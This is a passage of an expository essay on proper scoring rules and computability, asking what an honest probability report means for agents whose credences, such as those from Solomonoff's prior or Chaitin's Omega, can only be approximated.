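# Eliciting honest probability reports from agents whose beliefs can only be approximated

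## Scoring rules and the kinds of number a belief can be

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a reward or a penalty. Meteorologists devised the first ones to grade weather forecasts. Economists now use them to find out what people believe, and forecasting tournaments use them to compare participants. For example, Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Under either score, a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating exactly the probability she believes.

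A proper scoring rule guarantees that an agent maximizes her expected score by reporting her actual probability, but this assumes she can state that number. Some agents have definite beliefs that no finite computation can produce exactly, and it is much less clear what a scoring rule encourages them to report. The problem involves both the mathematics of scoring rules and the theory of what programs can compute.

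### Why honesty pays

Suppose an employer docks a forecaster's pay by the Brier score, the squared difference between her reported probability q and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). Write p for her credence, the probability she actually assigns to rain. By her own lights she will lose (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p
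= (p − q)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) comes from her uncertainty, and she can't change it. Her report q affects only (p − q)², which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. So if she cares only about her expected pay, she reports p.

Her regret is (p − q)², the score she expects to lose, given her credence p, by reporting q instead of p. If she believes 0.7 and reports 0.8, her regret is 0.01.

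Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score because he worried about forecasters "hedging", that is, studying the grading system instead of the weather. Under his score, he wrote, a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". (His own version adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out at exactly twice the one-number form above.)

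A sensible-looking rule can easily lack this property. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) works through the obvious candidate, which scores a forecaster by the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Suppose she believes 70% sunny, 20% cloudy, 10% rainy. Her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 if she reports honestly, but 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun. With only two outcomes, this rule amounts to penalising the absolute error |outcome − q|. The best report is then 1 whenever the credence is above one half and 0 whenever it is below, a general result that the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) set as an exercise. Penalising the squared error instead removes the incentive to exaggerate.

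Modifying a good scoring rule can also undermine its incentive for honesty. Meteorologists often use "skill scores", which rescale a forecaster's average score against a reference such as the historical climate record. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that skill scores generally reward some dishonesty even when the underlying score doesn't, although for the Brier version the gain from dishonesty fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

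The other standard rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher is better, and there is no lower limit. The forecaster's expected score for reporting q is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Subtracting this from what she would expect by reporting p gives her regret:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which information theorists use to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. Like (p − q)², it is zero only when q = p.

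The two formulas have the same best report but penalize bad reports very differently. One example of a bad report is saying 0.8 when the credence is 0.7, and another is saying 0.001 when the credence is 0.01. The Brier regrets are 0.01 and 0.000081, so the first mistake is penalized more than 120 times as heavily as the second. The log regrets are about 0.028 and 0.014, so the first is penalized only twice as heavily. Rounding a credence of 0.01 down to 0 gives a regret of 0.0001 under the Brier score and an infinite regret under the log score.

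The choice among strictly proper scoring rules affects what a forecaster should report only when she can't state her credence exactly. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different strictly proper rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and an agent that can't write down its credence is always an imperfect forecaster.

### The convex curve behind every such rule

A scoring rule is *proper* if, whatever a forecaster's credence, reporting it gets her the best expected score. It is *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. A rule that gives a score of 1 when the outcome she rated most likely happens, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 has the same expected score whether she reports 0.7, 0.51 or 1.

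John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, characterised the proper rules in 1956, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave the result its usual form in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery later proved a rigorous version that covers far more general kinds of outcome. In words: setting aside rules with badly placed infinities, a rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex function G, meaning a curve that bends upward all the way along. For a yes/no question, with S(q, 1) the reward for reporting q when the answer is yes and S(q, 0) the reward when it is no,

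S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) and S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q).

The graph of G over the interval from 0 to 1 illustrates the formula. The forecaster's report q selects the tangent line at q. She receives the line's height at 1 if the answer is yes and its height at 0 if the answer is no. With credence p, she expects a weighted average of the two heights, which is the line's height at p. Since G curves upward, it lies above each tangent except at the point of contact, so she does best by reporting p. Her regret for any other report is the vertical gap at p between the curve and the tangent she chose.

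The Brier score, negated to make it a reward, has G(p) = −p(1 − p), and the log score has G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A second description, which Gneiting and Raftery take from the statistician Mark Schervish, explains why the two rules penalize errors so differently. Suppose many people will act on the forecast, each with a threshold t. One carries an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 0.3, and another cancels a wedding if it is above 0.9. Reporting q instead of p changes a person's decision only if their threshold falls between the two numbers. A proper score adds up the resulting losses over all thresholds, with some choice of weights. Equal weights give the Brier score, and weights proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which are largest near 0 and 1, give the log score. A principal who picks a scoring rule is therefore in effect choosing which decisions matter, and so where an inaccurate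 report is tolerable.

### Calibration is something else

Many people instead judge forecasters by calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, it snows on 90% of the days for which they give a 90% chance of snow.

Calibration alone is a low standard. Brier's paper lists ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the rainy days from the dry ones. On Brier's 0-to-2 scale, this forecaster scores 0.42, which is worse than the 0.19 scored by the actual forecaster, who varied his numbers. The constant forecast lacks what Gneiting and Raftery call *sharpness*, or concentration on particular outcomes. They observe that forecasts taken straight from climate records are calibrated by construction but often not sharp.

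A forecaster can also be calibrated without being honest. Suppose she knows for certain which three of ten days will be wet, but still reports 0.3 for every day. She would pass any calibration check because it rains on three of the ten days, yet every report is a lie. The one-number form of the Brier score does penalize her, by 0.49 on each wet day and 0.09 on each dry one, or 0.21 a day on average. More commonly, a forecaster is honest but overconfident, and the events she gives a 90% chance happen 60% of the time. Strict properness concerns whether her reports match her credences and doesn't ensure that those credences are any good.

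### What a program can do with a number

The argument for honesty assumed only that p lies between 0 and 1, so it works equally for p = 0.7 and for a p that nobody could ever write out. But someone has to produce the report q, so it matters what kind of number p is.

Some credences, like 0.7, are terminating decimals and pose no problem. A credence of 1/3 has no terminating decimal, but two whole numbers specify it exactly (and in base 3 it is 0.1), so the agent can report it exactly unless the form accepts only decimal digits.

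A credence can also be a number like 1/π, about 0.3183, which is not a ratio of whole numbers. For example, a needle dropped on a floor with parallel lines spaced twice its length apart has a probability of exactly 1/π of landing across a line. Nobody can write out all the digits of 1/π, but a short program can produce as many as anyone wants. A number is *computable* if some program, given any error bound, halts with a fraction within that bound of the number. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, gave the first precise definition, showed that π and e are computable, and defined a number that no machine can compute.

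Turing defined a computable number as one whose digits a machine can print, whereas the modern definition requires a program that can approximate the number to any error bound. The two definitions agree for a single number, but the choice matters for an agent with a credence in each of infinitely many statements. *Computability and analysis* (2012) describes a theorem of Andrzej Mostowski which implies that, for some sequences of numbers, one program can approximate every member to any error bound but no program can print every member's digits. While the approximations to a credence stay around 0.5, a program can't safely print 4 or 5 as the first digit, because the next refinement might fall on the other side. Asking an agent for the digits of its credences is therefore a stronger demand than asking for values within 0.01, even when the credences are computable.

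For a number that is not computable, no program can give approximations with error bounds that shrink to zero. A number is *lower semicomputable* if a program can print a list of fractions that climbs towards it, even if no program can compute how far is left to climb. In 1949 Ernst Specker constructed the first such list whose limit is not computable. The most famous example of such a limit is a probability called Chaitin's Omega, which Barmpalias (2017) surveys in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*. Omega is the probability that a universal machine, one that can run any program, eventually halts when each bit it reads is chosen by a coin flip. The coin flips produce a given halting program of n bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so Omega is the sum of these probabilities over all the programs that halt.

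Approximating Omega from below is easy. We can run all the programs in parallel and, whenever one halts, add 2⁻ⁿ to a running total, where n is the program's length in bits. The total only rises, and it converges to Omega. But at every stage some programs are still running, and a short one that halts a trillion steps later will raise the total noticeably.

No cleverer method avoids this. Someone who had the first n bits of Omega could run the procedure until the total reached that value. After that, no other program of n bits or fewer could halt, because its contribution would carry the total past Omega. They would therefore know which programs up to that length halt, which is the halting problem, and no program can solve that in general.

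Omega belongs to a broad class of probabilities. Barmpalias notes that every lower semicomputable probability is the halting probability of some machine, and the values of Solomonoff's prior, a theoretical scheme that weights data by the programs that would generate it, are also lower semicomputable. Proof helps little more than computation in finding Omega's bits, because Chaitin proved that any fixed formal system can determine only finitely many of them.

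An agent with such a credence can approximate it from below but not from above. If one program produced increasing approximations that converge to the number and another produced decreasing ones that do the same, the number would be computable, since one could run both until the gap between them was as small as required.

The *limit computable* numbers are a wider class still. A program's successive guesses settle down to the number, but they may move in both directions and have no error bound. One example is the probability that a machine fed coin flips, as before, prints one symbol and then never prints another. The running estimate goes up each time some program prints its first symbol and down each time one prints a second. This probability is a difference of two lower semicomputable numbers, and *Singular Linear Differential-Algebraic Equations with Constant Coefficients Necessarily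 Admit Non-Computable Solutions* (2026) cites the fact that such a difference can be impossible to approach steadily from either side. An agent with a credence like that can't even say "at least 0.4" and be sure it will never have to retract it. *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* gives Ho's result that the limit computable numbers are exactly those that a program could compute to any error bound if it had a device that answered every halting question.

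Some natural probabilities lie beyond even these. In *Random numbers as probabilities of machine behaviour*, Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter (2016) consider the probability that a universal machine reading an endless stream of coin flips produces endless output. For each length n, the probability that the output reaches n symbols is lower semicomputable. The probability of endless output is the limit of these probabilities as n increases, so it is a limit of limits. Their theorem implies that no single computed sequence of guesses converges to this number, and that a program with the halting device couldn't compute it.

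### What "no finite representation" can mean

People sometimes describe a belief as having no finite representation. The phrase covers three situations, and they are not equally serious.

A belief that can only be approximated may just be a number with no finite decimal expansion, such as 1/3 or 1/π. This is mostly a problem of notation, since the agent can instead report a fraction or a short program that computes the number.

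Saying that a belief can only be approximated may mean that the number has no finite description. Most real numbers are like this. The finite texts in any language with a finite alphabet can be listed, first by length and then alphabetically, so the numbers they describe can be listed too. Cantor proved that no list contains all the real numbers between 0 and 1, and the numbers left over vastly outnumber those on the list. No one can give an example of a number without a finite description, because the example would be a description. Such numbers hardly matter for honest reporting. If an agent follows a procedure that someone could write down, and has seen a finite amount of evidence, then each of its credences can be finitely described as the number this procedure assigns to this statement on this evidence.

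The serious case is a number with a finite description that nobody can fully evaluate. Omega, for example, can be defined in one sentence. An agent whose credence was Omega could submit that sentence as its report, and the report would be exact and, in a fairly strong sense, honest. But the employer would have to compute (1 − Omega)² to settle the pay, and could only approximate it, just as the agent could only approximate Omega.

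If the employer insists on an ordinary number, the best report under the theorem is p itself, which the agent can't write down. Every fraction q that it can write has positive regret, and none is the best available, because another fraction between q and p would always do better. When the agent can approach p only from below, it also can't calculate how much regret it is accepting. This leaves open what the agent should report.

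## Agents whose probabilities can only be approximated

A credence equal to Omega is less contrived than it may look. The best-known mathematical model of an ideal learner has credences much like it, and so does any reasoner who is certain of every theorem of arithmetic. These credences are hard to compute because of abilities that one would want an ideal reasoner to have, not because anyone designed them to be.

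### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict any sequence of data. Write the data as a string of bits, and take a universal machine that reads coin flips, as in the definition of Omega. This one prints bits as it runs, can't erase them, and may go on printing forever. Solomonoff's prior, M, gives a string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x. As a sum over programs,

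M(x) = Σₚ 2⁻ⁿ⁽ᵖ⁾,

where p ranges over the programs that make the machine print x, possibly followed by more, and n(p) is the length of p in bits. (The length includes only the bits that the machine has read by the time x is complete, so the sum doesn't count one program many times with different endings.) A string of a million zeros gets a fairly high probability because a short program prints it. A million coin flips will almost certainly have no program much shorter than themselves, so their probability is tiny. An agent that has seen x then has credence M(x1)/M(x) that the next bit is 1.

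People take this scheme seriously because the agent's credences converge, with probability 1, to the probabilities of any computable process that generates the data. The scheme also has a guarantee in terms of the log score, which Sterkenburg (2026) derives in *Solomonoff Induction*. M is a weighted average of all the predictors that programs can approximate from below, so if a computable predictor has weight w in the average, M gives every string at least w times the probability that this predictor gives it. A forecaster's total log score on a string is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the whole string, so M's total never falls more than ln(1/w) behind the predictor's. For a weight of 1/1000, the gap is at most about 6.9 over the entire sequence, whatever the data.

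We get rising lower bounds on M(x) in the same way as for Omega, except that we count a program once it has printed x. If programs of 4, 6 and 7 bits have printed x so far, M(x) is at least 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/128, or about 0.086. If a 5-bit program later prints x too, the bound rises to about 0.117.

### The sequence that defeats it

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, prove that no program can supply error bounds for these totals. Suppose one could, so that M was computable. Then another program could build a sequence one bit at a time by computing the credence that the next bit is 1, then writing 0 if that credence is above one half and 1 otherwise. Each bit has probability at most 1/2 given the bits before it, so M gives the first t bits a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ.

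But the program that builds this sequence is one of the programs in the sum. If it is n bits long, it adds 2⁻ⁿ to the probability of every initial stretch of its output, so M can never fall below 2⁻ⁿ along the sequence. This contradicts the requirement that M be at most half of that after n + 1 bits, so M is not computable.

(There is a small gap here, because a program with only approximations can't always tell whether a number is above one half. An estimate to within 0.1 is good enough. Each bit then has probability at most 0.6, and 0.6ᵗ also drops below 2⁻ⁿ eventually.)

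The argument hardly depends on M, and Hilary Putnam used a version of it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write down a universal logic of induction. Sterkenburg restates it for any computable predictor. If each bit is always one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half, the resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. The predictor's log score gets worse by at least ln 2, about 0.69, with every bit, while a forecaster who knew the rule would lose nothing. So no computable agent can learn every computable pattern, and an agent that can must have credences that no program computes.

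### What evidence does to the bounds

The lower bounds on M(x) can only rise, but an agent that has observed x predicts the next bit using the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and its estimate of that ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the current bounds are 5/64 for M(x1) and 8/64 for M(x), so the estimate is 0.625. If a 5-bit program then prints x followed by 0, it adds 2/64 to the denominator, and the estimate falls to 0.5. If a 4-bit program next prints x followed by 1, it adds 4/64 to both bounds, and the estimate rises to about 0.64.

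A cleverer procedure wouldn't help, because these conditional probabilities are not lower semicomputable. Leike and Hutter proved this first, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose a program could list rising lower bounds that converge to the agent's credence that the next bit is 1. We could then search for a run of 1s after which the bound passes one half, write that run followed by a 0, and repeat this forever, each time continuing from the sequence so far. Each search must succeed, because the agent comes to expect another 1 after a long enough run of them. The sequence is computable, so the agent must come to predict it correctly. But it contains infinitely many 0s where the agent gave 1 more than half its probability, which is a contradiction.

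The conditional probabilities are only limit computable, so the agent loses its guaranteed lower bounds once it has evidence, which is also when it has something worth asking about.

### Missing mass

M is also odd in that M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x), because some programs print x and then never print anything more. An agent's *missing mass* is the amount by which its probabilities for all outcomes fall short of 1. After seeing x, the agent's missing mass for the next bit is 1 − (M(x0) + M(x1))/M(x). A short lemma explains why the missing mass is there, though it looks like a flaw.

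Suppose one program lists rising lower bounds that converge to an agent's credence in a statement A, another does the same for not-A, and the two credences add up to 1. Then both credences are computable. Subtracting the lower bounds for not-A from 1 gives falling upper bounds for A, and a number that programs can approach from both sides is computable. For example, if the bounds have reached 0.62 for A and 0.35 for not-A, the credence in A is between 0.62 and 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

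It follows that if an agent can approach all of its credences from below, and its credence in A is not computable, then its credences in A and not-A must add up to less than 1. The agent can't compute this shortfall. If it could, it could get upper bounds on its credence in A by subtracting its lower bounds for not-A from the actual total instead of from 1, and its credence in A would be computable. It can only compute a decreasing sequence of upper bounds on the shortfall.

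The lemma requires that the agent can approximate its credences in both A and not-A from below. An agent whose credence in A is Omega can have credence 1 − Omega in not-A, so that the two sum to 1, but it can approximate 1 − Omega only from above.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) discusses what missing probability mass might mean. In its simplest example, an agent gives probability 1/4 to a first bit of 0 and 1/4 to a first bit of 1, so half the probability is missing. One can read the missing half as the chance that the sequence ends before it starts, in which case the agent's probability for a 1 is 1/4. One can also treat it as a defect in predictors that fail to produce an answer, ignore those predictors, and rescale the rest to get 1/2. Or one can read it as total ignorance and represent the agent's state by the set of all distributions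 that give each bit at least 1/4, so its probability for a 1 lies anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. An employer who asks this agent for its probability could get any of these answers, depending on how the agent interprets the missing half.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing mass matches a real chance of the sequence ending. Sterkenburg is also sceptical. The scheme is supposed to be universal because any prediction problem can be written in bits, so he asks why the end of the sequence shouldn't be written in bits too. He regards missing mass mainly as a formal device that makes lower semicomputability possible.

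One of the two obvious repairs is normalization, which rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 at every step so that they add up to 1. The normalized prior has no missing mass, so by the lemma it would be computable if it were lower semicomputable. The diagonal argument shows that it is not computable, so it is only limit computable, not lower semicomputable.

The other repair is to count only programs that print forever. No algorithm can pick them out, but one can still define the resulting prior, the *measure mixture*. Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines it is not even limit computable, meaning that no algorithm can produce guesses that converge to its probabilities. For each number n, their proof includes in the machine a special program that runs the nth computer program on one input after another and prints another bit each time a run halts. The special program prints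 forever only if the nth program halts on every input, and no sequence of computed guesses settles whether it does for every n. They arrange the rest of the machine so that a difference between two of the prior's probabilities shows whether the nth program halts on every input. Computed guesses that converged to the probabilities would therefore settle this for every n, which is impossible.

| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Probability of what comes next |
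|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's M | lower semicomputable | limit computable |
| M, normalized | limit computable | limit computable |
| Measure mixture | not limit computable for some machines | not limit computable for some machines |
| Measure mixture, normalized | not limit computable for some machines | not limit computable for some machines |

Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of reasoning must be at least limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary program can approach it and it is useless as a guide to practice. M is limit computable, but the measure mixture is not.

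### Other agents with the same problem

The same conclusion applies to an agent that is certain about mathematics. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) considers an agent that has a credence in every sentence of arithmetic and gives probability 1 to everything provable from the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Its credence that one of two incompatible sentences is true is the sum of its credences in each, so its credences in a sentence and its negation sum to 1. By the missing-mass lemma, lower bounds for all of these credences would make them computable.

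These agents' credences can't be computable. If they were, a program could go through the sentences in order and accept each sentence or its negation, whichever it first found to have positive probability together with everything accepted so far. The result would be a computable, consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic and proves or refutes every sentence. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no such theory exists.

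Limit computable credences exist. An algorithm can accept each sentence provisionally, and if it finds a proof that the sentence conflicts with earlier ones, switch to the negation and reconsider everything after it. Each verdict eventually settles, but nobody can tell when. The accepted sentences form a theory, and averaging several such theories gives credences between 0 and 1. With two theories weighted 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the estimate for a sentence might stay at 0.3 for a million years and then jump to 1.

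Mercier and colleagues think much less of limit computability than Leike and Hutter do: "For finite beings like us, a miss here is as good as a mile." They compare it with large-sample statistics, which also relies on results about limits. Statisticians usually know something about how fast their estimates converge, but the agent here does not. The criticism seems right about any single report, because a limit computable credence gives the agent a procedure to run but no reason to trust the number it has when the employer asks for it.

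The problem gets worse if the agent's credence that some number has a property must also equal the limit, as n grows, of its credence that one of the numbers up to n has it. Mercier and colleagues prove that the agent then has credence 1 in every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 in every false one. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no formula of arithmetic can define such credences. An agent can avoid all these problems by giving up certainty about theorems it hasn't yet proved, as the algorithms called logical inductors do.

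Even an agent with a computable prior can end up with a credence that isn't computable. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) constructs two computable random quantities such that the distribution of one given the other encodes the halting problem. *Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited* (2016) gives a simpler example. Take a computable list of rising fractions a₁, a₂, … whose limit α is not computable, like Specker's. An agent will measure X and then Y, both between 0 and 1. When X is between 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ and 1/2ⁿ, Y is equally likely to be anywhere between aₙ and 1. A program can compute all the joint probabilities, since values of X very close to 0 hardly affect them. But if the agent learns that X is exactly 0, its natural credence is the limit as X shrinks to 0, which makes Y equally likely to be anywhere between α and 1.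 If α is below 0.9, the agent's credence that Y exceeds 0.9 is then 0.1/(1 − α), which no program can compute.

This case is easier to avoid than the others because it requires an exact measurement. Ackerman and colleagues prove that conditional probabilities are computable when the measurement includes independent, computable noise with a smooth enough distribution. Real instruments have noise, so the problem may never arise in ordinary statistical practice. No similar remedy exists for an agent that must learn every computable pattern or know every theorem.

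### Neth's dilemma

Nobody can run M, so anyone inspired by it has to run something else. In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that this undermines the standard defence of Solomonoff's prior.

M depends on the choice of universal machine, because the machine determines which programs are short. On some machines, "ten zeros and then ones forever" is simpler than "zeros forever". Defenders answer that the effect of this choice disappears as data accumulate. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), switching machines changes the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence by at most a constant. To the objection that nobody can compute M, defenders answer that one can use a computable approximation. Neth argues that these two answers can't be combined, because different computable approximations need not converge to each other.

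Two agents can see the same evidence forever and never agree, even if their probabilities are computable approximations, P and Q, with no missing mass. The diagonal argument gives a computable sequence on which P's credence in the next bit never exceeds 1/2. Q may well give that whole sequence a probability of 0.01, in which case Q's credence in the next bit tends to 1 if the data follow the sequence. The usual convergence theorems exclude such cases by assuming that both agents give probability zero to the same events.

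One reply is to restore that kind of agreement. Zaffora Blando proves that two computable Bayesian agents converge if they agree on which data streams are algorithmically random, meaning roughly that the streams satisfy the statistical laws expected of typical data. The result covers agents with limited computing power, but those who meet the condition share an assumption about the world, and each still has a computable sequence it can't learn, so it doesn't support the claim to universality.

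Another option is to stop treating M as the agent's prior. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, argue that computable probability theory is the right framework for the credences of realistic reasoners. Lopez-Wild (2024), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, also argues for using computable analysis to describe more realistic agents. An agent with a computable prior can give its prior probabilities to within any error bound, which removes most of the difficulty of reporting them.

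Sterkenburg's reassessment makes it hard to defend M by insisting that it is the agent's prior and that the approximations are only tools for reporting it. The agent can't wait forever before each prediction, so it needs a way to decide when to stop approximating. If a program could make that decision, the agent's actual predictions come from a computable predictor, which has its own diagonal sequence and lacks the guarantee that made M attractive. If no program could make it, the approximations aren't really available to the agent.

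Sterkenburg adds that "approximate M" is almost empty advice, because any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of M for some choice of universal machine and limit on running time. He concludes that no universal prediction method exists and that designers should think about which assumptions they are building in. His argument depends on choosing the machine after the prediction method. If an agent and its employer fix the machine in advance, the running totals are lower bounds on M(x), and anyone can show that a reported M(x) below the current total is wrong. There is no such check for conditional probabilities, which are what employers usually want.

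### Which number is the belief?

Suppose two agents approximate the same conditional probability, using the same machine and the same evidence. The second agent runs the first agent's program but adds 1/n to the nth estimate. Their estimates differ at every step but converge to the same limit. (In Neth's case, by contrast, each agent has settled on a computable predictor, and they disagree however much data comes in.) Do these two agents have the same belief?

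If an agent's belief is the limit of its estimates, then an agent can have probabilities that can only be approximated. One reason to accept this view is that, given another hour, the agent would revise its current estimate without learning anything new about the world, which suggests that the estimate was only a step in working out what it believes. But a program that has printed 0.4 a trillion times may still settle on 0.9, so only the program determines the limit, and nobody can infer it from the agent's behaviour. A physical agent will also stop running eventually, and some computable prior will fit everything it ever did just as well as the limit does.

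If the belief is instead the current estimate, the two agents never share a belief, and no agent ever has M as its prior.

Ordinary statisticians face a milder version of this uncertainty. In *Testing for Priors*, Lopez-Wild argues that in common statistical problems people are unsure which prior best represents their beliefs. He develops a method for choosing priors and argues that the different priors it produces can each be taken to represent the agent's credences.

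An agent that can only approximate its probabilities can sometimes choose a nearly optimal action even when it cannot find the best one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, study an agent that chooses actions using a version of Solomonoff's prior. Finding an exactly optimal action is not limit computable in general, partly because the agent may be unable to tell whether two actions are tied. But an agent that accepts any action within a fixed margin of the best can be limit computable.

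Calculating a report's regret under a scoring rule requires deciding which number counts as the agent's credence. Suppose the agent's current estimate is 0.4, the limit of its estimates is 0.7, and it reports 0.4. Its Brier regret is zero if its credence is the current estimate and 0.09 if its credence is the limit, though the agent cannot compute the 0.09.

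## The view that a close enough number is an honest report

A weather forecaster whose credence is 0.3183 can say 30% without being accused of lying. The simplest advice for an agent that can't write out its credence is to compute for a while, round, and report the result, as she does. Someone who takes this view can accept all the facts about uncomputable numbers and still deny that they matter, because honest reports don't have to be exact.

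An obvious objection is that such an agent has no best report. If its credence is 1/π, as in the needle example, and it may use as many decimal places as it likes, it can always report a closer number by using more of them.

| Report | Error | Brier regret | Log regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.018 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.32 | 0.0017 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.318 | 0.00031 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
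| 0.3183 | 0.0000099 | 9.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Each report beats the one above it, and the list never ends, so the agent can't follow the instruction "choose the report with the best expected score." But this matters very little, because making the error ten times smaller makes the Brier regret a hundred times smaller. If the employer deducted a million dollars times the Brier score from the agent's pay, reporting 0.3183 instead of its exact probability would cost the agent about a hundredth of a cent in expectation.

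The complaint also depends on the form having no limit on digits. *LLM eBay* (2026), a proposal for a market in fine-tuned language models, includes a proof that under the quadratic (Brier) rule the best allowed report is the one nearest to the credence, if the set of allowed reports is closed. A closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The set of all finite decimals is not closed, because 0.3, 0.32, 0.318 and so on converge to 1/π, which is not in the set. Limiting reports to four decimal places makes the set closed, and the best report of 1/π is then 0.3183.

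Under the log score, the report nearest to an agent's credence isn't always the best one. On a form that accepts two decimal places, the nearest report to a credence of 0.0045 is 0.00, which has infinite log regret, while 0.01 has a log regret of 0.0019.

*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) shows that restricting the credences forecasters may have produces essentially no new proper scoring rules, as long as averages of the remaining credences cover the same range as before. Averages of irrational numbers between 0 and 1 cover everything between 0 and 1, so a scoring rule that makes honesty optimal for irrational credences is just an ordinary proper rule.

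### A good score requires a close report

A report is *ε-truthful* if it is within ε of the agent's credence. For a credence of 1/π, the report 0.32 is 0.01-truthful. Under the Brier score, an ε-truthful report has regret at most ε². The employer also needs the converse, that an agent with a nearly optimal expected score must have given a nearly honest report. Otherwise an agent could report a number far from its credence with almost no loss in expected score.

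Some definitions of approximate honesty don't require a rule to penalize lying. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) defines a rule as ε-approximately proper if no misreport gains more than ε over honesty. A rule that pays the same amount for every report satisfies this with ε = 0, even though an agent loses nothing by lying.

Fiat, Karlin and colleagues (2018), in *Approaching Utopia*, give a stronger condition, which they developed while designing auctions to limit the harm from spiteful bidders. They call a mechanism c-strongly truthful if a lie of size d always lowers the liar's utility by at least ½cd². They prove that this is equivalent to strong convexity, which for a scoring rule means that the second derivative of the curve G is at least c everywhere. The gap between the curve and a tangent, which is the regret, is then at least ½cd² at a distance d from the point of contact.

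*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2012) gives the constant c for yes/no questions as 2 for the Brier score, 4 for the log score and 1 for the spherical score. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²). If an agent's regret is R, its report is within √(2R/c) of its credence. An agent that gives up at most 0.0001 in expected score must report within 0.01 of its credence under the Brier score, 0.0071 under the log score and 0.0141 under the spherical score.

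The same inequality limits how far outside incentives can move a report. Suppose a forecaster's boss likes high numbers and rewards her at a rate of 0.02 per unit of exaggeration, on the scale of the Brier score. If she exaggerates by d, she gains 0.02d from her boss and loses d² in expected score. She does best with d = 0.01, and exaggerating by more than 0.02 is worse for her than being honest. Fiat and colleagues use a similar comparison to bound how far a spiteful bidder will depart from the truth. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) has a similar result for contests with a single winner, where forecasters normally have a reason to make extreme reports. The organiser adds random noise to the total scores before choosing the winner. With enough noise, any report further than γ from a forecaster's belief is strictly worse for her than some other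 report, whatever her rivals do. The noise required is proportional to 1/γ.

*Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2024) proves that shrinking regret forces the report towards the credence exactly when the rule is strictly proper. It also proves that, for a broad class of strictly proper rules, no general guarantee on the distance between report and credence improves on the square root of the regret. Choosing a cleverer rule from that class therefore does not get around the problem that small misreports are punished only lightly. To keep agents within 0.001 of their credences, an employer must rely on differences in expected score of roughly a millionth, so agents lose little by rounding and precision is hard to enforce.

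With many possible outcomes, the Brier score's guarantee gets much weaker. Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner (2019), in *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning*, measure a misreport by adding up its absolute errors over all the outcomes. Under the log score, a given total error guarantees the same minimum regret however many outcomes there are, but under the Brier score that minimum shrinks as the number of outcomes grows. Suppose an agent gives each of 1,000 outcomes a credence of 0.001, but reports 0.0015 for half of them and 0.0005 for the rest. It has assigned a quarter of its probability to the wrong outcomes. Its regret is about 0.14 under the log score but only 0.00025 under the Brier score, even on the larger 0-to-2 scale. A small Brier regret is therefore poor evidence that an agent is honest about which of a thousand words comes next, though it is good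 evidence that an agent is honest about whether it will rain.

### Knowing that a report is close

All of this concerns what happens if a report is close to the credence, but it doesn't show that an agent can make a close report on purpose.

An agent with a computable credence can choose an error bound of 0.005, run its program until it halts, and report the result, knowing that its Brier regret is at most 0.000025.

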